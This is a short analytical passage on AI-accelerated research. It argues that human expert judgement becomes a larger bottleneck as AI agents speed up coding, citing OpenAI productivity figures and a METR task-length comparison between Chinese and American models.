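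Before that point, human experts could become more important. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research as a set of necessary tasks, some of which only humans can do. As AI speeds up the other tasks, the human ones take up a larger share of the total time. If a project needs 50 hours of coding and 50 hours of an expert's judgement, and AI cuts the coding to one hour, the expert's work accounts for 50 of the remaining 51 hours. Losing her would then set the lab back more than it would have before, until AI can do her part as well.

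OpenAI figures cited by Huxiu suggest that either computing power or the attention of the people in charge now limits research. Between May and October 2026, the work that AI agents did for each researcher per day rose from half a working day to 5.7 working days. But by October, the number of experiments per active researcher was only 1.68 times its 2025 level. Another possible explanation is that the experiments became larger or better.

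Chinese labs will probably depend on human experts for longer than American labs, because their AI systems are less capable. If Chinese models are seven months behind on METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete, and that length doubles every 3.6 months, they can handle tasks only about a quarter as long as American models can, or around seven hours instead of 27. An experienced OpenAI researcher might therefore be more useful in Beijing than in San Francisco, because AI can do less of her job there. She would also have to work without the American models she was used to.
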